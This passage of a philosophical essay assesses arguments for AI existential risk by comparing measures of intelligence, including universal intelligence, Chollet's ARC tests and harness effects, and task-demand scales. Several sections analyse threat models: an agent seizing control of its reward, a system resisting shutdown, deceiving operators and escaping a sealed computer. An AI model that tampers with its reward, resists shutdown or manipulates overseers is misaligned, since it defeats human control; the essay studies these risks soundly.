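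Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad says that anyone who believes this has to explain what "intelligent" means here and why so large an increase should bring great power or a matching ability to design better systems.

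That challenge is fair, but whether progress in games looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad invites advocates to supply metrics that grow exponentially, and these odds are one such metric, though they may be no better than ratings as a measure of intelligence.

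His argument that good ideas become harder to find has the same difficulty when applied to intelligence, because we can't say whether intelligence is getting harder to increase until we have chosen a unit. Computer chips have an agreed unit, and he cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But suppose each step between the three chess programs in the table took the same effort. The effort per unit of intelligence then rose tenfold if the unit is I, fell tenfold if it is 1/(1 − I), and stayed the same if we count nines.

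This doesn't help the advocates much, since they predict explosive growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* replies to recent philosophical criticism by defending a weaker claim. It accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. That claim is compatible with a bounded scale because it doesn't require unlimited growth.

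Another possible reply is that even if no single AI system were orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, many fast copies of each system could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work. Work is easier to count than intelligence, for example in hours of skilled human labour. But the growth premise is then about the amount of work, so the danger premise must be too. It would have to be that enough work by systems no more intelligent than people could put those systems beyond human control.

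## Can one score support both growth and danger?

Using one score throughout keeps the meaning of "intelligence" fixed, but each premise still has to be true of that score. If the score is universal intelligence, Υ, the growth premise is that AI systems will reach a Υ far above the human one. This may well happen, because better learning algorithms scored higher on Legg and Veness's approximate test and engineers keep finding better ones. But nobody knows what humans score, and because Υ cannot exceed 1, a machine can get far above us only if we are low on the scale.

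The orthogonality thesis has a worse problem, which comes from the definition itself.

### A brilliant agent with a low score

With Υ in place of "intelligence", the orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of Υ can go with more or less any final goal. But Υ measures how much reward an agent collects, so only an agent that pursues reward can score highly. Legg and Hutter write that an agent's goal in their framework is "in a sense" fixed.

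Suppose a world has two buttons. The right button gives a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The left button makes a paperclip and gives no reward. A paperclip maximizer understands the buttons at once and presses left forever. Its value in this world is 0, the same as that of an agent too stupid to press either button. This happens wherever making paperclips and earning reward require different actions. A paperclip maximizer clever enough to take over the world could therefore have a lower Υ than a very basic learner.

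In a broader sense the goal is flexible, because designers can attach reward to anything. If engineers rewarded an agent with a high Υ for making paperclips, it would make a great many. But its final goal, which is the kind of goal Bostrom's thesis is about, would still be reward, and it would stop making paperclips if it found an easier way to get reward.

An agent can also have a nearly perfect Υ and a strange goal in our world. For example, the agent that copied AIXI except after one irregular sequence of observations could pursue paperclips after that sequence instead of doing nothing, and its score would still be almost perfect. If our world begins with that sequence, the agent has both a high score and the goal of making paperclips, as the orthogonality thesis allows. But its score comes from the reward it would collect in other worlds and would be just as high if the agent were hopeless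 at making paperclips, so the score can't support the danger premise.

### Scoring each agent by its own goal

Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. An obvious repair is to let each agent's own final goal do this job. The new score keeps Υ's weights but replaces expected reward:

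**own-goal score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · U(π, μ)**, where U(π, μ) is how fully, from 0 to 1, the agent can expect to achieve its own goal in environment μ.

In the two-button world, the paperclip maximizer now gets the highest possible score, and so does an agent that wants only to leave both buttons alone.

| Agent | What it does | Value by supplied reward | Value by its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Presses right | 1 | 1 |
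| Paperclip maximizer | Presses left | 0 | 1 |
| Idler | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

All three agents tie because each is scored against its own goal, even though the idler doesn't need to understand anything. We can still compare agents with the same goal, such as two paperclip maximizers. But a paperclip maximizer that scores 0.8 isn't clearly more intelligent than a reward seeker that scores 0.7, and the growth premise requires comparisons between machines and people, whose goals differ.

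Growth also becomes too easy. A system could reach the top of the scale by rewriting its goal so that any outcome would satisfy it, and such a system would threaten nobody.

A better repair is to score every agent on the same set of goals, by asking how well it would do if it had each one and averaging the results. This works for AIXI, because its equations keep reward separate from the machinery that predicts and plans. The orthogonality thesis becomes almost trivial for such a design, since the score measures machinery that would work equally well for any goal. But a neural network has no separate goal component that engineers can swap for another. They would have to retrain it, which could change its abilities too. To score a person, we would have to know how well she would pursue goals she doesn't have, such as how well she would make paperclips if she wanted nothing else.

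### What a high score leaves out

Even if one of these repairs works, a high score is not enough to make a system dangerous. The system also has to be competent in this world, and incompetence there would barely lower its score.

To be dangerous, a system needs resources as well as skill. Υ compares agents that have the same actions available in each environment, so two copies of one program have the same Υ even if one runs on a sealed computer and the other manages a power grid. Skill can sometimes bring access. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists ways an AI might become powerful enough to decide large events, including understanding human minds well enough to manipulate us. A system that could do this might talk its way out of the sealed computer. But the list treats manipulation, learning new domains and devising unforeseen strategies as separate properties, and we can't tell from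 a single score which of them a system has.

Finally, the system has to beat the people trying to stop it, who may have AI of their own. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI development could scale up to comprehensive services at a superintelligent level. If the people resisting the system can use such services, it may have no advantage over them, even if it is far above any unaided human. In the same way, if two chess players both gain 400 rating points, the odds between them stay the same. A proponent of the danger premise can reply that the other AI systems might not take our side. That is a serious possibility, especially if developers train them all in similar ways, but it depends on the systems' goals and loyalties, which can't be inferred from anyone's score.

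A system that is very good at dealing with people could use that skill to meet all of these conditions, so they aren't independent. The danger premise is also only that such a system *could* escape. Still, anyone defending the premise has to argue for each condition.

### Can the chess computer leave the board?

Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do serious damage if people design or use it badly. But they doubt it could become an existential risk, because a chess program never considers anything outside its game. They ask whether AlphaGo poses no such risk because it lacks the breadth in Legg and Hutter's definition, and how a purely instrumental system would begin to consider other environments.

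A measure that covers all computable environments partly answers the question. For example, an environment might reward an agent for winning at tic-tac-toe and then, after 100 turns, show it a lever that gives a larger reward than winning does. An agent that considers only the board misses the larger reward. Υ includes a huge number of environments like this, many of them simple, so an agent that is always stuck in its first task can't score very highly. AIXI starts by considering every computable environment, so it doesn't begin with a task.

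AIXI also keeps the same goal when it takes a wider view. Müller and Cannon agree with Fox and Shulman that AIXI and similar systems have no room for revising their reward functions. Yet Müller and Cannon conclude that no notion of intelligence is both "general enough" for existential risk and "instrumental enough" to exclude ethical reflection on goals. AIXI seems to be a counterexample, at least in theory, because it can consider anything computable as a means, and nothing it learns can change what it maximizes.

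AIXI is only a theoretical counterexample because no computer can run it, and a very high Υ doesn't guarantee success in our world. An agent's breadth also depends on its evidence. Suppose an agent has seen nothing but chess positions. "The world is a chessboard" and "a computer on Earth is running a chess program" explain them equally well, but if the second takes 200 more bits to describe, AIXI's rule gives it 2²⁰⁰ times less weight. An agent that applies Occam's razor perfectly might therefore never consider anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon are right about such systems, but their objection is much weaker against a system that has read a large part of the internet, because its observations make no sense without a wider world.

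Müller and Cannon allow that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, with some that widen the frame without making every goal open to question. The argument for AI risk requires a system in that middle range.

### When the goal is reward itself

Agents that seek reward score higher on Υ, which suggests a different argument that doesn't need the orthogonality thesis. If all agents with a high Υ want reward, we only have to show that wanting reward is dangerous.

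The worry that an AI might seize the source of its reward is almost as old as AIXI. According to Hibbard, Hutter suggested in 2005 that an advanced AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. Hibbard himself had proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as reward. He later admitted that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. The resulting reward would count fully toward the AI's Υ score, because an environment can contain whatever produces the reward, and the formula doesn't distinguish between earning reward and seizing its source.

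Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turned the worry into a detailed argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes can never separate the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

Suppose a cleaning robot's owner rates how clean the house is every evening by typing a number from 0 to 1, which the robot receives as its reward. The robot could explain its past rewards by how clean the floors were or by the number typed. Both explanations fit every evening so far, but they predict different rewards if the robot reaches the keyboard and types 1 while the floors are dirty. If the robot tried this, it would receive a 1, and the explanation about floors would fail. The explanation about the number can't fail this way, because the reward is always the number typed.

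The experiment is worth trying even if the robot thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the robot gives the explanation about the number a 10% chance, earns 0.6 an evening by cleaning, and expects 10,000 more evenings. If that explanation is wrong, the robot loses at most 0.6 by typing the number. If it is right, the robot can earn 1 every evening from then on, or about 4,000 more than it would by cleaning, so its expected gain is about 400.

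The argument rests on six assumptions, several of which say only what is likely:

- An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the reward signal itself.
- An experiment to decide between the two hypotheses looks cheap on both of them.
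- If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
- An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

An agent that controls its reward then has a reason to keep that control. People who might take the keyboard back threaten it, while more energy and equipment make it more secure. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that outcompetes us for energy and leaves none for growing food. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the researchers' explanation for general readers, concludes that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

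The best-known criticism is that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimizer if, for example, it reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. An agent that had come to care about pizza would choose the pizza, even if reward had shaped that preference. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to training methods that adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, without building a model of the world. Cohen and colleagues' agent plans ahead in an environment it is still learning about, so the criticism doesn't straightforwardly apply to it.

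Cohen has replied that advanced agents will probably have to test rival models of what leads to reward, because they would otherwise fail at some tasks. For example, an agent playing an unfamiliar video game has to find out what scores points. This is convincing for tasks like that, but an agent can use reward as evidence of what to do in a new game without preferring reward to everything else. Cohen's reply is strongest for agents with a very high Υ, which by definition are good at getting reward in unfamiliar environments. It is weaker for the systems engineers train, because we don't know whether they have a high Υ.

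Other ways to avoid the danger depend on the agent's design. A robot that maximized only this evening's reward would keep cleaning, because cleaning earns 0.6 and typing the number has an expected reward of 0.1. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, imitation, risk aversion and other remedies, and explain their concerns about each. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems that only imitate people would likely not cause human extinction. This limits the scope of the 2022 argument, though many current systems learn to imitate human text and are then trained further with rewards.

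*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over us, and then constructs an agent that learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor. Under an assumption that the paper tests empirically, this agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward, so it has no reason to interfere there. If this is right, an agent can be very good at collecting reward without seeking power, and whether it seeks power depends on how its designers arrange the reward.

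The argument from reward explains why the agent would have a motive to take control. It does much less to show that the agent would succeed, because its assumption about winning games is close to the danger premise. If "advanced" means able to defeat us in any contest that can be won, the assumption is true by definition, but then it is hard to show that anyone will build an advanced agent. If "advanced" means good at learning and planning, the assumption needs the same support as the danger premise.

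### The same premises in bits

Optimization power is measured against an agent's own preferences, so ignoring reward doesn't lower a paperclip maximizer's score. The orthogonality thesis therefore mostly holds under this measure, although some goals limit the score. An agent that cares only whether the outcome falls in the better or the worse half of the possibilities can never score more than 1 bit, however clever it is. The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis can allow for such exceptions. Comparing agents with different goals is still a problem, as it is with the own-goal version of Υ.

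The danger premise is false if every kind of outcome counts toward the score, because a few harmless lines of code that print alternating digits can score millions of bits. The premise is much more plausible if only outcomes that people are fighting over count. Suppose operators mean to switch a system off on Friday, the system prefers to keep running, and a system in its position would normally have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving the weekend. Surviving is then worth 20 bits. If the dispute is about who controls the world's computers and power stations, a system that reliably gets high scores can overcome us, so the danger premise is close to true by definition.

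But the growth premise is now hard to support. A system gets a score only for outcomes it has reached, so it has no score for a contest with people until the contest takes place. Small or simulated contests provide some evidence, but we would still need an argument that their results carry over to large ones. Waiting for high scores in large contests would mean waiting for the disaster that the argument is meant to help us avoid.

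Yudkowsky measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, so we can no longer infer danger from a high score. A small program could score highly because it uses very little electricity, yet achieve too little in total to threaten anyone.

### Skill or getting one's way

Both measures have the same trade-off. The closer a score is to measuring power over the world, rather than what researchers can test, the more informative it is about danger, but the harder it is to show that AI systems will get a high one.

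| What "far more intelligent than humans" means | What would show growth | What danger still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Much better at learning and planning in computer tests | Rising test results | Competence in this world, resources and an advantage over opponents |
| Much better at achieving goals here, with present resources | Results from real work | An advantage that lasts when people resist |
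| Able to get its way against people trying to stop it | Success in such contests | Almost nothing |

Someone who argues for AI risk doesn't have to find one meaning that makes both premises easy. They can use algorithmic skill in the growth premise and then say how they think it leads to power:

1. AI systems will come to exceed humans greatly in algorithmic skill.
2. A system that greatly exceeds humans in algorithmic skill could gain the power to get its way against them.
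3. A system with that power could escape human control and determine what happens.

The second step is a *linking premise*. It gives two quantities different names and states how they are connected, so the argument doesn't equivocate. The argument about Anna, who has a doctorate in history, failed because it used "doctor" in two senses. If someone added the premise that everyone with a doctorate may prescribe antibiotics, the argument would be valid, and we could reject it because the new premise is false. Most arguments in science and politics include steps like this, such as from smoking to lung damage or from drought to food prices, and these steps don't make them fallacious.

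This is a good reply to the charge of equivocation between skill and power, and it doesn't need a universal measure of intelligence. It is also consistent with Müller and Cannon's view, since they allow that there may be a sound argument they haven't considered. Critics can still reject the linking premise, but they then have to explain why skill would not bring power.

The linking premise needs support for both motive and ability. Cohen and colleagues supply a motive for agents that want reward. For other goals, Häggström appeals to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources are useful steps toward almost any final goal. The case for ability usually relies on human history, in which planning, communication and cooperation gave our species power over the rest of nature. This history is evidence that skill can bring power,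 but people acquired that power collectively, over many generations, and without opposition from a species using comparable skills. To support the danger premise, the link has to hold for a system whose opponents can cut off its electricity, and it has to include a rough estimate of how much skill would be enough.

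## Are learning efficiency and difficulty-based tests better measures?

To estimate how much skill would be enough, we need a measure that researchers can apply to real systems, and universal intelligence, Υ, isn't one. One alternative starts from how efficiently a system learns, and another from how hard a task it can manage.

The best-known version of the first approach is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure because developers can raise a system's skill without making it better at learning anything else, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it more training data. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has encountered and handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar old one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but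 it would still fail in a situation unlike those it had stored.

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have learned it using abilities that also work elsewhere. We can't infer the same from Deep Blue's skill, because its engineers did the thinking. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

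### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen copy of what it can do at one task after training. The skill program takes the test, but the score belongs to the learner:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (P + E)], where the sum runs over every training sequence C after which the learner reaches the required skill.

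- **Required skill (θ)** is the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- **Task value (ω)** is how much we care about solving it. Chollet calls this choice subjective.
- **Probability (P(C))** is the chance that training follows sequence C. Sequences after which the learner falls short add nothing.
- **Generalization difficulty (GD)** compares two programs, the shortest one that solves the task and the shortest one that would have done perfectly in training. It is the share of the first that someone would still have to supply, given the second and the learner's initial state. (Chollet's text calls it the share "explained", but his formula gives the share left unexplained.)
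- **Priors (P)** are the share of the shortest solution that the learner contains before training.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant new information the learner receives in training, relative to the length of the shortest solution. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again each time it comes up.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly.

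Suppose a task has a value of 1 and a required skill of 1, and each of three systems always reaches that skill.

| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three solve the task, but the fast learner scores four times as high as the slow one, and the ready-made program scores zero. If only half of the fast learner's possible training sequences led to success, its score would fall to 0.3.

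The fast learner's score couldn't rise much further. A learner that ends up with the shortest solution must get the information in it from priors or experience, so the two add up to at least about 1. Since generalization difficulty can't exceed 1, the score on this task can't go much above 1 either. (A learner that found a different solution might need less information.) As with Υ, a machine can score many times higher than people only if people score low.

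Priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so no program can compute them in general, and they vary with the reference machine. We can estimate whether a system reaches the required skill by running it, but we choose the tasks and the value of each.

Chollet accepts this last kind of dependence. He thinks human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest route. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale, and recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

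### How the ARC tests stand in for the formula

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is designed to hold priors and experience fixed rather than calculate them. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three tries to produce the second one exactly.

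The small number of examples limits experience. To limit priors, the tasks are meant to require only *core knowledge*, which some developmental psychologists think people have from birth. This includes knowing that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. The test tasks are secret so that developers can't work out the answers in advance, and a system has to generalize to solve them.

Chollet admits that ARC doesn't quantify how much generalization each task requires, that nobody has shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and that there may be shortcuts to solving the tasks. He also writes that systems with more prior knowledge than such a test assumes should not be compared on it. The test limits what a system can learn from its examples but not what it already knows. Today's language models have learned from a large part of the internet, so by Chollet's rule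 they should not be compared on it.

People do well on these tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and that at least two members of the public solved each task in a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. AI systems have recently caught up. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on that version and 97.5% on the original, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

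ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, comes closer to measuring learning efficiency. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared. An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore scores 1%. An AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the human, and thinking between actions doesn't lower its score.

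Scores on ARC Prize's standard test rose quickly:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Some of this rise may reflect practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When a game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

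### Does the test measure the model or the system around it?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best score on the standard harness.

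The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap. It scored 7.8% on the official harness, but OpenAI reported 38.3% when it ran the model with retained reasoning and condensed context. So the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% uses scores from different kinds of harness, though Astra has a large lead on either kind.

A harness can contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-designed harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the intelligence behind the high score was mostly the designers'. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet proposes banning harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

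By that rule the 99.9% is a legitimate score, but it belongs to the model and its memory system together. Testing with the adapter also seems closer to the conditions for the human players, who didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. For the argument about AI risk, what matters is the system people run, including its memory and tools, because that is what might escape control.

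### Fast learners and dangerous systems

If "intelligence" means skill-acquisition efficiency, the growth premise is that AI systems will come to need far less knowledge and experience than people to learn new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence for this. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level.

That puts it above the human level on this test, but not necessarily far above. Every level takes some minimum number of actions, so a player can't keep halving the count, and the official score gives no credit for beating people. The comparison also leaves out everything Astra learned before the test, which Chollet's formula would count as priors if relevant. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

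Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit, so he allows for machines more intelligent than people. But he rejects an intelligence explosion. He argued in a 2017 essay that what a mind can achieve depends on its body, surroundings and civilization, so improving the brain alone wouldn't produce runaway growth. The growth premise doesn't require an explosion, but anyone who adopts his measure can't cite him in support of one.

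The danger premise fits this measure badly because a system can be dangerous through skills it already has. A program with thousands of working attacks on common software and a reliable plan for using them could do enormous damage on its first day without learning anything, yet Chollet's formula would not count the skills it had from the start. Conversely, a very efficient learner that had not yet learned anything would be harmless. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

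Existing systems can also be highly skilled yet do poorly on new tasks. In July 2026, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted Sol's achievements in mathematics and coding with its 7.8% score on games that people find fairly easy. OpenAI later reported 38.3% with a different harness, which showed that the harness explained part of the contrast, but this score was still well below the human level.

A defender of Chollet's measure can reply that fast learning makes a system dangerous in new situations, and that people who resist a system will deliberately put it in such situations, for example by changing passwords, disconnecting machines or setting traps. Chollet's discussion of OpenAI Five supports this reply. That program trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found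 ways to beat it reliably.

This is good evidence that stored skill can fail in a long contest, but weaker evidence that it can fail in a short one, because days may be too long if a system can do irreversible harm in an hour. A system with enough stored skill might also rarely encounter anything new. Learning from little experience matters most when mistakes have serious consequences, as they would for a system that gets only one chance to escape.

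Even then, the system has to learn quickly, and Chollet's formula counts information, not time. He mentions efficiency in time, computing, energy and risk as possible additions. A measure for the danger premise would have to include time and the skills the system already has.

### Plotting success against difficulty

*Universal psychometrics* is the attempt to measure the abilities of people, animals and machines in the same way. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test of this kind in 2010. Legg and Veness describe its aim as measuring artificial, terrestrial or even extraterrestrial life without bias toward humans.

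Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called it an *anytime test* because the examiner can stop it at any point and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate with more time. The test is also adaptive. It gives harder problems to a subject that does well and easier ones to a subject that does badly, so less time is wasted on problems that are far too easy or too hard. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), from the same research project, expressed the hope that this approach would let scientists measure the intelligence of apes, humans and machines.

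A test for such different subjects needs different interfaces. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) says that the task must stay exactly the same while its presentation suits each subject, as when a person sees coloured squares and a program receives symbols. But Q-learning, a simple algorithm, did about as well as people on the project's prototype test. The paper concludes that the prototype may still have been universal but didn't measure intelligence properly.

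Hernández-Orallo's approach plots a subject's success rate against task difficulty, instead of adding up weighted results as Υ does. He defines difficulty as the effort needed to construct a solution, a definition Chollet cites.

Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues later separated two properties of the resulting curve. *Capability* is the area under it, roughly how much difficulty the subject can handle overall. *Generality* is how consistently the subject succeeds up to its limit, which shows in how sharply the curve falls. In this example, two systems have the same capability:

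| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Patchy system | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3 |

The steady system solves every task up to level 3 and none above it, so it is as general as it can be for its capability. The patchy system solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it knows half the subjects very well.

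This clarifies the growth premise, because "far above humans" could mean reaching harder tasks, succeeding more consistently, or both. But we can't settle the danger premise with these two numbers unless we also know which tasks an escape requires. If it requires four independent tasks of level 3, the steady system always succeeds and the patchy one succeeds one time in 16. If it requires a single task of level 6, the steady system always fails and the patchy one succeeds half the time.

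The curve also depends on how we define difficulty and which tasks we include at each level. If we removed all the subjects the patchy system doesn't know, it would have perfect generality and twice its former capability.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

Hernández-Orallo also helped develop a recent method that rates what each task demands, presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with a weakness of average scores. The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics contest, but we can't tell from that average whether it will solve a particular problem, even if we know that the problem is very easy or very hard.

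Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because test-takers are more likely to make a mistake on a page of ten additions than on a single addition, even though the page doesn't require better arithmetic. A language model rates each question from 0 to "5 or above" on these scales, using written guidelines that describe each level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

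The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales and tested 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the model's success against the questions' demand and used the curve to estimate the model's ability. Larger models mostly had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics. They were also better at understanding other minds, which surprised the researchers.

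The ratings can help predict results on new questions. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, however strong its third is. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings. It did better than predictors based on numerical representations of the questions' text or on fine-tuned language models, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it.

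These scales are useful for the growth premise because a model's ability estimate doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so researchers can use the same scales for later systems. The scales also have no maximum in principle, but the guidelines put everything from level 5 up into one category. Someone would have to define higher levels before the scales could distinguish a system slightly above level 5 from one far above it. All 15 subjects were language models, so researchers would still have to test people in the same way.

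The method is more useful for the danger premise than a single total, because we could rate the demands of each step in a possible escape and compare them with a system's abilities. For example, deceiving an operator would require a good understanding of other minds, and breaking into a server would require technical knowledge. But Zhou and colleagues tested their predictions on benchmark questions, which don't react to the model. Human opponents can make each step harder once they notice the attempt, so the demands of an escape depend partly on how they respond.

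The result is also a profile of 18 numbers, so we can't always use it to determine which of two systems is more intelligent. If one system has abilities of 5 and 2 on two of the scales and another has 3 and 4, the first system is better on one scale and worse on the other. Ranking them overall would again require weights.

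## Can the argument compare abilities task by task instead?

If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, it scores higher whatever weights we choose. This relation is called *dominance*, and an argument for AI risk could use it in place of a score. The growth premise would be that AI systems will come to dominate humans. The danger premise would be that a system which dominates humans could escape their control.

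### Why dominance needs no weights

If system P dominates system Q on a finite list of tasks, P has a higher weighted score under every set of positive weights. The difference between their scores is the sum of P's leads on the tasks, each multiplied by that task's weight. This sum is positive because no lead is negative and at least one is positive.

Conversely, if P scores higher than Q under every set of positive weights, P must dominate Q. Suppose Q were better on one task by 0.1, while P's leads on the other tasks added up to 5. If that one task had a weight of 1 and each of the others had a weight of 0.01, P would lose 0.1 on the one and gain only 0.05 on the others, so Q would score higher. Whatever the size of the leads, a small enough weight on the other tasks puts Q ahead. P can't tie with Q on every task either, because their scores would then be equal.

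In the earlier example, the generalist had values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in environments A, B and C, and the specialist had 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Neither dominates the other, so which one scores higher depends on the weights. An all-rounder with values of 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0 dominates both. The table compares their scores under three sets of weights from earlier sections.

| Weights of A, B and C | Generalist | Specialist | All-rounder |
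|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/8, 1/32 | 0.219 | 0.069 | 0.281 |
| 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.266 | 0.347 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Dominance doesn't need a unit of intelligence either. It depends only on how the systems rank on each task, so stretching a task's scale, as Hutter did with chess, doesn't affect it. But for the same reason, it can't show how far one system is ahead. A machine that did slightly better than us on one task and tied with us on the rest would dominate us. The growth premise says that AI systems will *greatly* exceed humans, so it also needs a minimum lead on each task, which someone has to choose.

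Häggström relies on dominance in the footnote where he says that intelligence has many dimensions. He takes "increasing an agent's intelligence" to mean raising it on at least one dimension without lowering it on any other. This lets him talk about more and less intelligent agents without reducing intelligence to a single number. But under this definition, an agent that gets better at mathematics and worse at remembering has become neither more nor less intelligent.

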